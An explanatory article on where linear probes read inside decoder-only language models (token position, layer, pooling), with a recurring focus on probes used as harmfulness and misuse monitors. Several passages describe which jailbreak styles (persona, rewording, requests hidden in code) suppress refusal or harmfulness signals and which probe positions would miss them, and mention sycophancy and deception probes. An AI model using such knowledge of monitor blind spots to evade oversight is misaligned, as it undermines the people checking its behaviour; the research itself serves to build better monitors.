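# Choosing where a probe reads: token position, pooling and attention sinks in decoder-only language models

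## What a probe reads, and why its site is part of the claim

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations without changing the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it predicts the next word of a text. The probe uses some of them to estimate a property, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model carries. Developers use them as monitors, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their experiments informed the misuse monitors Google has deployed in Gemini.

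A model produces an activation vector for every token at every layer, and the experimenter chooses the few that a probe uses. Depending on that choice, the same recipe may produce a probe that does no better than guessing or one that gets more than 90% of answers right.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special control symbols. Decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat systems, take a sequence of tokens and compute a probability for each possible next one. The model first turns every token into a vector, which in large models can have tens of thousands of coordinates, and then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Write h(ℓ, t) for the vector at position t after layer ℓ, and h(0, t) for the starting vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer makes two additions:

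u(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention output at t

h(ℓ, t) = u(ℓ, t) + MLP(u(ℓ, t))

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Since both steps add to what is already there, h(ℓ, t) is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers up to ℓ have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

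Attention is the only step that carries information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For position t, a head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the streams at different positions and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at t. The causal mask sets the weight of every position after t to zero. Because the mask applies at every layer, h(ℓ, t) can depend only on tokens 1 to t.

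Before the first layer, though, h(0, t) reflects only the token at t, because attention has not yet added information from earlier tokens. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes on causal yes/no questions to recover the answer that the evidence in each question supported. The probes read the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. Probe accuracy was 0.500 at layer 0, which is chance, and 0.988 at layer 4.

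### One prompt, position by position

A conversation with a chat model is a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. A chat template wraps each message in control tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. The layout below shows the example from Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, without its date lines. Each word, punctuation mark, control marker and blank line counts as one token.

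| Position | What stands there | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the input | BOS token ("beginning of sequence") |
| 2–5 | header naming the system role, blank line | template tokens |
| 6–10 | "You are a helpful assistant" | system text |
| 11–15 | end-of-turn marker, header naming the user role, blank line | template tokens |
| 16–22 | "What is the capital of France?" | user text; 22, the question mark, is the last instruction token |
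| 23–27 | end-of-turn marker, header naming the assistant role, blank line | turn boundary; 27 is the last prompt token |
| 28 onward | the model's answer | reply |

Because of the causal mask, the activations at positions 1 to 15 of this prompt, which come before the question, are the same whatever the user asks. Llama and Mistral models put the same BOS token at position 1 of every prompt, according to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), so h(ℓ, 1) is identical for all inputs at every layer and a probe can extract nothing from it. In the Qwen model the paper examined, the first token varied from prompt to prompt.

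Positions 22 and 27 can both depend on the whole question. The five turn-boundary tokens are the same for every request, so they add no information about the question. Any difference between readings at the two positions must come from what the model computes in between.

Even "the last token" is ambiguous. Hugging Face's software has a setting that appends the tokens that open the assistant's reply. This prompt ends at position 27 with the setting on and at position 23, the end-of-turn marker, with it off. Two laboratories could therefore both report a last-token probe but have read different tokens. Templates also differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base, so position names are more reliable than position numbers for comparing probes across models.

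The layout also determines when a probe can read each position. During prefill, the model processes the full prompt in parallel (IBM's *What is LLM inference?*) before it generates anything. The activations at positions 1 to 27 therefore exist before the reply begins, and a monitor that reads them can still stop it. The model then generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token adds a position to read.

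### From activations to a decision

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h(ℓ, t) + b

The weight vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score grows as the activation moves along it. Logistic regression, the most common way to find w and b, also passes the score through an S-shaped function to get a probability. When the probe reads several tokens, a pooling rule turns them into one score for the text, for example by averaging all the token scores or keeping only the last.

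A monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that set off the alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful examples that do not. Suppose two harmful requests score 2.1 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.9 and −1.0. A threshold of 0 catches both harmful requests but also flags one of the two harmless ones, so the false-positive rate is one half. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false alarm but misses the harmful request that scored 0.4.

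AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. In the example, the probe ranks three of the four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. An uninformative probe gets 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because no single threshold is comparable across the kinds of probe they test. AUROC is useful for comparing layers for the same reason, since their scores can be on different scales. It does not measure how many false alarms a deployed monitor will raise, because that depends on the threshold.

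### What a testable claim has to name

No probing experiment could refute the claim "the model represents harmfulness", because it doesn't specify where the probe should read. A model with 32 layers has 864 residual-stream vectors on the 27-token prompt above, not counting averages over several tokens. The property may be readable at one vector even if a probe fails at another, and when a probe is picked because it did best among all 864, part of its success may be luck.

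In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) define "decodable" relative to a layer and a position, and warn that a poor choice can make a signal look absent when it is there. The choice of tokens made a clear difference in their own experiment. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, navigate small mazes, and trained probes on its written reasoning to predict the next move. At layer 15, linear probes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.800 on tokens where a separate readout gave high probability to direction words. Probes trained and tested on random tokens at that layer reached 0.655, with chance at 0.25. Moving between layers 11 and 20 hardly changed the result. Two models and one family of mazes are limited evidence that position generally matters more than depth, but they are enough to show that a layer number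 alone does not specify where a probe reads.

A probe's site consists of the layer, the component, the set of token positions and the pooling rule. The component is usually the residual stream, but it can also be the output of a single attention head or MLP. A complete hypothesis specifies what is readable, at which site, and before which event. For example, an experiment could falsify the hypothesis that, on new requests, a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 16, at the last instruction token alone, separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9 before the model generates the first token of its reply.

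A claim about a probe should name the tokens it reads, because moving the probe can change what it measures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the last instruction token group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last prompt token group mainly by whether the model goes on to refuse. In the layout above, a probe at position 22 would thus detect whether the request is harmful, and one at position 27 would detect something closer to whether the model is about to refuse. The two results agree for most requests, so the difference is easy to miss. They differ when a model accepts a harmful request, which is the case a safety monitor is meant to catch.

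Moving the reading by one token can change what it shows. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the activations of two prompts and translates the difference into vocabulary, with no trained classifier. For "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the late-layer difference at "Japan" consisted of place words on one side and money words on the other, which correspond to the relation each prompt asks about. When "is" was added to both prompts and the reading was taken at that token, the difference consisted of candidate answers, namely capital cities and names of currencies.

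Position does not always matter this much. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes at three turn-boundary tokens to measure how strongly a model prefers a task. In the middle-to-late layers, the probes from all three tokens pointed in nearly the same direction, and the paper treats the choice among them as a small optimisation. Averaging over the words of the task did visibly worse on Gemma, the only model where the paper tried it. Whether neighbouring positions are interchangeable should be measured for each property.

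The choice of layer can change how far a claim generalizes without much changing the main score. On the kind of question they were trained on, Ding and Zhang's probes scored 0.994 at layer 16 and 0.981 at layer 24. On a second set of causal questions, built from nonsense words, the layer-16 probe scored 0.506 and the layer-24 probe 0.844. Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after looking at these transfer scores, so 0.844 is probably an overestimate. The drop at layer 16 doesn't depend on that choice, so the claim that "the causal answer is readable at layer 16" holds only for the first dataset, with a probe fitted to it.

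A pooling rule is incomplete unless it specifies which tokens it covers. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data for high-stakes situations, template tokens made up 53% of each row and were the same in both classes, so they excluded the template from the average. For deception, they also excluded the system text, because it explicitly told the model to be honest or deceptive, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word alone.

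Stating whether a probe reads before or after an event shows whether it can predict that event or only detect it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probed models for judgements such as whether a person acted intentionally, reading at the step where the model produces its answer label. A high score there might reflect only the choice of answer already under way. The paper therefore repeated the test at the last input token, before any response, and average balanced accuracy was if anything higher, at 73.8% against 71.1%. This supports the stronger claim that the information is readable before the model begins to respond. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines its site as layers 23 and 24, at or before the last token of the reasoning step under test, so later text cannot leak into the score. Bajwa and Poesio's probe for sycophancy,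 meaning deference to a user's false belief, reads the reply itself. It can detect the behaviour once the words exist, but a good score is not evidence that the behaviour could have been predicted.

### Two experiments called site ablation

The phrase "site ablation" can refer to either of two experiments. In a site comparison, the researcher leaves the model's computation unchanged, trains the same kind of probe afresh at several sites and compares the scores on the same examples. Dimofte and colleagues describe the most exhaustive form, a sweep that trains a separate probe for every combination of layer and position. In activation ablation, which needs no probe, the researcher replaces the activation at a site, for example with an average over many texts, then runs the rest of the model and checks whether its behaviour changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière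 and Buckner, 2024) also describes a close relative, activation patching, in which the replacement activation comes from a run on a different prompt.

A site comparison shows where a property can be read, while activation ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on what is at that site. A good result in a site comparison doesn't predict the result of an ablation, because a model may carry information that it never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. On the account they adopt, an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probing supplies evidence only for the first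 condition.

Ding and Zhang's results show that a model's answers can fail to reflect information that a probe can read. Their questions set evidence against common sense, for instance by stipulating a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe at the last prompt token recovered the answer supported by the evidence in about 97% of cases, but the model's own yes or no from that position was right only about half the time. Interventions can expose a similar gap between what a probe reads and what changes the model's answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), copying the whole last-layer activation at the final prompt token from one prompt into another carried the first prompt's answer across in 20 of 20 trials per model. Copying only the coordinate that a linear probe reads never did so, at any layer.

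## Choosing the token position

Later tokens can depend on more of the text, so the last token is a natural default. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models for several tasks at once, trained linear classifiers to predict task labels from single tokens. At layer 23, accuracy was 47–57% at the 30th token from the end and 82–90% at the last token.

But later tokens can encode different properties from earlier ones, not just draw on more context, as the contrast between harmfulness and refusal showed. Dimofte and colleagues sort the usual choices into fixed positions, such as the final input token; positions tied to the signal, such as the last token of a name; and rules that combine many tokens. Each choice is a guess about where a probe can read a property, and later work has narrowed several of the best-known guesses.

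### Names and other content words

The activation at a content word can reflect only the text up to and including that word. If a name spans several tokens, only the last of them can reflect the whole name, so the last token is a sensible place to look for what the model associates with a person or a city.

A probe for a literal word can fail at the word's own token, because the activation there may no longer identify the word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B to recover the token at a position and its neighbours. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes consistently failed to recover that token and the ones before it, which did not happen at other kinds of token.

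A content token is also a poor position for judging a whole request. The activation at "bomb" is identical in "Explain the bomb plot of 1605" and "Explain the bomb recipe in this file", because the requests differ only after that word.

### The exact answer token

For a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct, the obvious content token to read is the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In a long reply that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city, the exact answer is "Hartford". The activation there can depend on the question, the reply so far and the answer.

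Earlier probes had mostly read the last token of the reply or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues let four models answer freely on ten datasets and trained linear probes to detect wrong answers, choosing the best layer for each token on validation data. These are the AUROC values for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test for gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics:

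| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, bias | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, bias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The gain over reading at the last token of the reply ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. The signal is strong just after the prompt, weakens as the reply goes on, peaks at the answer and rises again somewhat towards the end. This pattern held across nearly all the datasets and models. The probes did not transfer between tasks that need different skills, so the choice of position seems to generalize better than a probe's weights.

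Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, that the signal at this token has two sources. They studied 12 models on four question-answering datasets, blocking attention from later tokens to the key words of the question in every layer up to the one the probe read. Some of the probe's predictions flipped, while others barely changed. When they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, most of the predictions that had held up under blocking held up again. In those cases the probe was relying on the answer itself. Such cases were more common for obscure facts, where the models' answers were also less accurate. A single AUROC for the exact answer token therefore averages over two kinds of evidence, and anyone who needs the probe for obscure facts should test it on those separately.

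A probe that reads at the exact answer also needs a way to find it. Orgad and colleagues used a second prompt to a language model to find the answer in each reply, and a live monitor would need a similar step. Many replies, such as stories or plans, have no exact answer.

### Full stops and commas

Two papers from October 2023 found information about whole statements, on subjects such as cities and films, in the activations at full stops. The activation at a full stop can depend on the complete sentence. Because the token is the same in every example, a probe can't score well just by recognising it.

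Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to decide where to probe for truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt asking whether the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and a second version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model moved towards the answer "TRUE". Three places mattered: the name of the city, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the last token of the prompt. They chose the full stop, at layer 15 in this model, rather than the last word, where statements sometimes grouped by that word (for example, all those ending in "China"), whether true or false.

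Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found something similar for positive and negative feeling. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which characters love or hate parties, and measured whether the model predicted that one of them would feel excited or nervous at a gala. They then held the attention pattern fixed and swapped in activations from stories with the opposite feelings. Swapping the phrases but not their commas reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. The reliance on punctuation grew with distance. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases when no text separated the characters' likes and dislikes from the rest of the story, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

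The result also held, more weakly, in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points.

Neither result carries over to every model. Marks and Tegmark noted that the largest LLaMA-2 model stored information at punctuation in a more context-dependent way. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles, then set activations to zero either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of 12 layers. This was true of one of 24 layers in DeepSeek and of none in Gemma. Setting activations to zero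 is a crude intervention, and it tests what a model uses rather than what a probe can read. Still, these differences are reason enough to test punctuation positions in a new model before relying on them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dispute the practice of probing the last token. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia" makes no true or false claim until "Latvia", and they see no reason to assume that the model carries the signal intact to the full stop. Across 16 models, common truth probes trained on last tokens did markedly worse when applied to every token of a sentence. They confidently classified words such as "city" and "of" as true or false, though these come before the claim is complete.

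This is good evidence against applying a last-token probe at each token of a text. It is weaker evidence that the full stop is the wrong place to read, since those probes were not trained on words like "of". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a last-token probe with a third class, for statements that are neither true nor false. It did about as well there as their own method, which searches the sentence for informative tokens, but their method generalized better to new topics.

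Which punctuation mark a probe reads may matter less than the text before it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) replaced the final colon of its prompts with a full stop, and the direction that separates true from false hardly changed, especially in later layers.

### The last instruction token and the end of the prompt

The last instruction token is the first position that can depend on the user's whole request. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this position group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last prompt token group by whether the model refuses. They needed a special experimental design to show this.

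In ordinary test data the two properties usually occur together, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests could be detecting either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model may stop refusing a prompt when the marker that closes the user's turn is removed, which suggests that the template tokens matter.

The researchers grouped harmful and harmless instructions by whether the model refused or accepted them. The correctly handled instructions, meaning refused harmful ones and accepted harmless ones, defined two clusters of activations. The researchers then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful instructions were closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last prompt token, both results reversed.

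To test whether the two signals play different roles, which clustering alone can't show, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. They then compared it with a refusal direction. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them, so the two directions could not be distinguished by refusals alone.

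The reply-inversion test separates them by changing what "No" means. After each request, the researchers asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The researchers' examples are a request to make a cake and one to make a bomb:

| Request | Normal answer | Intervention | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | No | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
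| Cake | No | add the refusal direction | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | add the refusal direction | No |

The bomb example is more decisive than the cake example, where a direction that merely pushes the model towards "No" would leave the answer unchanged. If the refusal direction made the bomb request look more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". It became "No", so the refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever they mean in context, while the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request.

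Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to classify harmful prompts. This was one of Latent Guard's best results against Llama Guard, and the researchers describe its performance across all tests as comparable or better. The signal also changed little after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. A refusal probe would be a bad choice for such models because the fine-tuning removes the behaviour it tracks.

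Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) built on the same distinction in *HARC*. They computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token they read from, so labelling the training data "harmful" does not alone determine what a probe learns. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the two directions were close together at layer 12 and nearly perpendicular only in late layers such as 27. Moving the probe from one token to the other therefore changes little except at layers where the two directions differ clearly.

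The other limit concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Successful attacks that had the model adopt a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Attacks that reworded the request did the opposite, and attacks that hid it in program code suppressed both. A probe at the last instruction token would probably catch the persona attacks and miss many of the others. Latent Guard's success with persuasion therefore may not extend to other kinds of rewording.

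### When neighbouring positions agree

At the turn boundary, the model has processed the whole prompt but written nothing, so this is the natural place to predict what it will do next. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found nearly parallel probes at different boundary tokens, which suggests that the choice among these tokens can make almost no difference.

The study had models choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a score for each task and trained linear probes to predict the scores. It compared probes at three tokens: the end-of-turn marker, the name of the assistant's role, and the newline that ends the prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, the correlations between predicted and actual scores differed by less than 0.01 across these tokens. In a sweep over 20 layers, the best correlation was 0.835 for the role name and 0.825 for the end-of-turn marker. In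 Qwen-3.5-122B, the role name and the newline did slightly better than the end-of-turn marker, so the study's probes read the newline in Qwen and the end-of-turn marker in Gemma.

This fits Zhao and colleagues' results. All three tokens in the preference study belong to the template, whereas the harmfulness result comes from comparing the end of the user's text with the end of the template.

For other properties, the end of the user's text is the better place to read. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) probed a Qwen3 model for whether a choice was short-term or long-term. The probe first read the newline at the end of the prompt, with an accuracy of about 93%. At the last token of the choice itself, accuracy was 99.2%, and the vector for steering the model between the two classes was more than eleven times as long. Part of that gain may come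 from the words themselves, because a last token such as "decades" would reveal the class, while a newline has only the information that attention has moved to it. The last token of the choice is therefore better for classifying the text, but not necessarily for measuring the model's own preference.

Activations at the turn boundary also carry some information about whether the answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations taken after the question and before the reply began. In models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted correctness on other knowledge datasets, and did better than the models' stated confidence.

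The prediction gets harder when the model reasons at length before it answers. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a small neural network. But when the target was the share of attempts that succeed, the network lost more accuracy than the linear probe did, so some of the information may be missing before the reasoning starts.

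### Reply tokens and the newline after an answer

Each reply token can depend on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Probing reply tokens suits questions about what the model is doing, such as whether it is writing harmful text.

Reply tokens can reveal harm that the prompt tokens miss. Chua and colleagues computed directions from activations averaged over the first 32 reply tokens and found that successful persona and rewording attacks then looked much like ordinary harmful replies. Attacks hidden in code gave a weaker signal but were still distinguishable from harmless replies. The models kept writing the harmful text despite this signal. A monitor reading these tokens could interrupt such a reply only after it had begun.

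The separation may also look cleaner than it would in use. The signal appears at different points for different attacks, so the comparison uses the token where the signal peaks for each type of attack. A monitor can't choose its token that way because the type of attack isn't known in advance.

If the model ends its answer with a line break, that newline is a good place to probe for whether the answer is correct, because its activation can depend on the complete answer and the token is the same in every example. The closest evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who found that probing the token right after the exact answer, whatever it was, worked about as well as probing the answer's last token. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that newline. The newline after the answer is easy to confuse with the one that ends the prompt, which comes before the answer exists.

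Reading after the reply can reverse a result. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gave Gemma an evil persona and supplied a reply that carried out the task. At the end of that reply, probe scores were higher for harmful tasks than for benign ones. At the end of the user's message, they were still higher for benign tasks, but by less than usual.

### Timing leaks

A timing leak occurs when a probe reads tokens that come after the outcome in the text, and the researcher reports detecting the outcome as predicting it.

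If refusals begin with an apology, a refusal probe that averages activations over the first ten reply tokens only has to recognise the apology. Its AUROC may be close to 1, but that doesn't show whether the probe could predict a refusal early enough for a developer to act before it happens.

The rows of Orgad and colleagues' results differ in the same way. The probe at the end of the question predicts whether the model will make an error, while the probe at the exact answer token detects whether it has made one. Their scores on trivia with Mistral-7B, 0.76 and 0.85, are therefore for different tasks, and the lower score doesn't mean that the end of the question is a bad position. Orgad and colleagues point out that a probe reading from the prompt can't distinguish between a right and a wrong answer sampled from that prompt.

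The rule that finds the token can also leak information from later text. "The last token before the model starts to refuse" comes before the refusal, but you can only locate it if you know that a refusal follows. You can check for this by cutting the text off right after the chosen token and rerunning the rule. Because of the causal mask, the activation at that token stays the same, so if the rule no longer finds the token, it was relying on the removed text.

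A reading taken partway through a reply can still count as a prediction, as long as the event comes later. For example, a probe on the first 32 tokens could count as predicting whether the reply will go on to give working instructions, provided those tokens don't already contain them.

### From a monitoring question to candidate positions

These considerations give a short procedure for choosing what to compare:

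1. Write down the property, the event and the deadline. "Is this request harmful?" and "will the model comply?" are different properties, and a monitor that must block a reply has an earlier deadline than one that may interrupt it.
2. Rule out every token after the deadline, and every token that can only be found with later text.
3. Take the earliest remaining token that can depend on all the relevant evidence. For a request, that is the last instruction token.
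4. Add the position most likely to carry a property that could be mistaken for the target, and collect examples where the two properties disagree. For harmfulness, that means the last prompt token and harmful requests that the model accepts.
5. Add a content token or punctuation mark if there is a specific reason to expect the signal there. Keep only one of several neighbouring template tokens, unless a small trial shows that they differ.

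Applied to three questions, the procedure gives these candidates:

| Question | Deadline | Candidate positions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | before the reply | last instruction token; last prompt token |
| Will the answer be wrong? | before the reply | last token of the name asked about; last instruction token; last prompt token |
| Is the answer just given wrong? | end of the reply | exact answer token; token right after it; full stop of that sentence; last token of the reply |

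Two to five candidate positions are usually enough. With only one, there is no way to notice that the probe reads a neighbouring property, but each extra position gives a useless probe another chance to score well by luck. If there is no good reason to prefer any position, Dimofte and colleagues' method can produce a first list by ranking positions without labelled data.

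## Why the best position changes with depth

The best position for a probe depends on the layer, because information moves between tokens as the model processes the text. Early layers hold a fact at the token where the user wrote it. In some middle layer, attention heads copy the fact to later positions, where the last layers use it to predict the next token. A probe at one of those later positions can therefore fail at layer 15 and succeed at layer 22.

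### A toy case with one copied fact

Suppose h(19, t) contains no information about a fact written earlier in the prompt, but h(20, t) does contain some. Since only attention moves information between positions, layer 20's attention must have brought it from an earlier position that already held it after layer 19. A linear probe that starts to succeed at layer 20 doesn't by itself show that this happened, because the MLP may have made information already at position t easier to read.

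Take a model with 28 layers and this ten-token prompt:

river : M , stone : K . river :

The correct continuation is M, the letter at token 3. In this toy example, one head in layer 20 copies the letter to token 10, and no other head moves it. In the last few layers, the prediction of the next token replaces whatever each position held before. The example leaves out the separate path that the first token often takes through the layers. For each cell of the table below, a researcher trains a new probe on many such prompts to name the letter at token 3.

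| Position | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–2 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Token 3, "M" | the letter | the letter | the letter | little; mostly the comma that comes next |
| Tokens 4–9 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Token 10, the last colon | nothing | nothing | a copy of the letter | the letter the model is about to write |

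The causal mask prevents tokens 1 and 2 from carrying information about the letter. Tokens 4 to 9 could carry it, but no attention head in this model copies it there.

A layer sweep at a single position can be misleading about when the model has information about the letter. At token 10, probe accuracy is at chance up to layer 19 and near perfect from layer 20, but a probe at token 3 can read the letter from the start. A sweep at token 3 alone would suggest that the model has lost the letter by layer 28, when it is in fact at token 10 and about to become the answer. Comparing positions at a single layer is also unreliable, because the result depends on the layer. The probe at token 3 is more accurate at layer 15, the two are equally accurate at layer 22, and the probe at token 10 is more accurate at layer 28.

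Some published sweeps vary the layer but read from only one token position. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either agreed with what the model had memorised or contradicted it. They trained probes at the last position to detect the contradiction. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from about layer 8 and peaked at layer 14. The researchers concluded that the residual stream contains no information about the conflict in early layers, but their probes support this only for the last position. Tokens inside the passage may have carried the signal in those layers.

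They also trained probes to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. These probes improved up to layer 16, two layers after the first signal peaked, so the best layer depends on the property being probed, even at one fixed token.

### Tracing the copy in real models

Activation patching has shown that one token can carry different information at different depths. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that takes images and text. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the prompt asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. They copied activations from one run into another with a different image and question. They designed the pairs of runs so that the model's new answer would show what information the copied activation had carried.

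At the colon where the model gives its answer, the results depended on the layer:

| Layers patched at the colon | What the model answered | What the colon carried |
|---|---|---|
| up to 20 | its original letter, in at least 99.6% of cases | nothing that affected the answer |
| 23–29 | the letter in its own image, at the place the other run had picked out | the location of the answer |
| 30 and above | the other run's letter, in at least 95% of cases | the answer |

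The shape word carried the location earlier, at layers 16 to 20, though its effect was weaker. Sixteen attention heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, moved the location from the shape word to the colon. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads in the same layers. A probe for the location is therefore worth trying on the shape word at around layer 18 and on the colon at around layer 25. The task is artificial, but the researchers found the same kinds of head in models from the same family with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

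Results on ordinary text are similar but more complicated. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which also has 36 layers, on repeating a name from its prompt, such as "Einstein". The last position could get the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in its first half, but it did for many windows in its second half. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, so copying in this model is not a single event as it was in the toy example.

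He and colleagues also tested whether the tokens in between hold a copy. They blocked the last position from reading only the name, and almost all the answers were wrong. This corresponds to the empty row for tokens 4 to 9. But when a fitting description such as "a physicist" followed the name, the description sometimes held enough information for the model to recover the name.

### RIFT: estimating the layer of the copy

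Patching every layer and position is slow. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, propose a cheaper way to find a layer worth examining, using only the attention weights from a single run. They treat the model as a network of resistors. A route from a token to the answer position takes one step per layer, and each step either stays at the same position or jumps to a later one. The conductance of a step from position j to position i in layer ℓ is

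c = ½ (A + δ)

where A is the attention weight from i to j, averaged over the layer's heads, and δ is 1 if the step stays in place and 0 if it jumps. The resistance of a route is the sum of 1/c over its steps. RIFT finds the route with the lowest resistance, and a token's score is 1 divided by that resistance. To test the scores, the researchers replaced tokens one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for its answer. The correlation between score and change was 0.52–0.68 across nine sets of prompts.

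In 94–100% of 576 prompts, the best route for the token that held the answer was a single jump to the answer position. On artificial lookup tasks much like the toy, the jump was usually at layer 20 of 28 in two Qwen3-1.7B models and at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Across these three models, the jump was at exactly that layer in 87% of prompts and within one layer of it in 99%. The layer was less consistent in Llama-3.2-3B, where the most common one, 16 of 28, accounted for 51% of prompts. It also varied more on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

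The high share of single jumps partly reflects the scoring. A jump with an attention weight of 0.1 has a resistance of 20, while a step that stays in place has a resistance between 1 and 2. A route through an intermediate token needs two jumps, so it can have a lower total resistance only if each jump has roughly twice the attention weight of the direct one. Attention weights also show where a position draws information from, but not what that information is.

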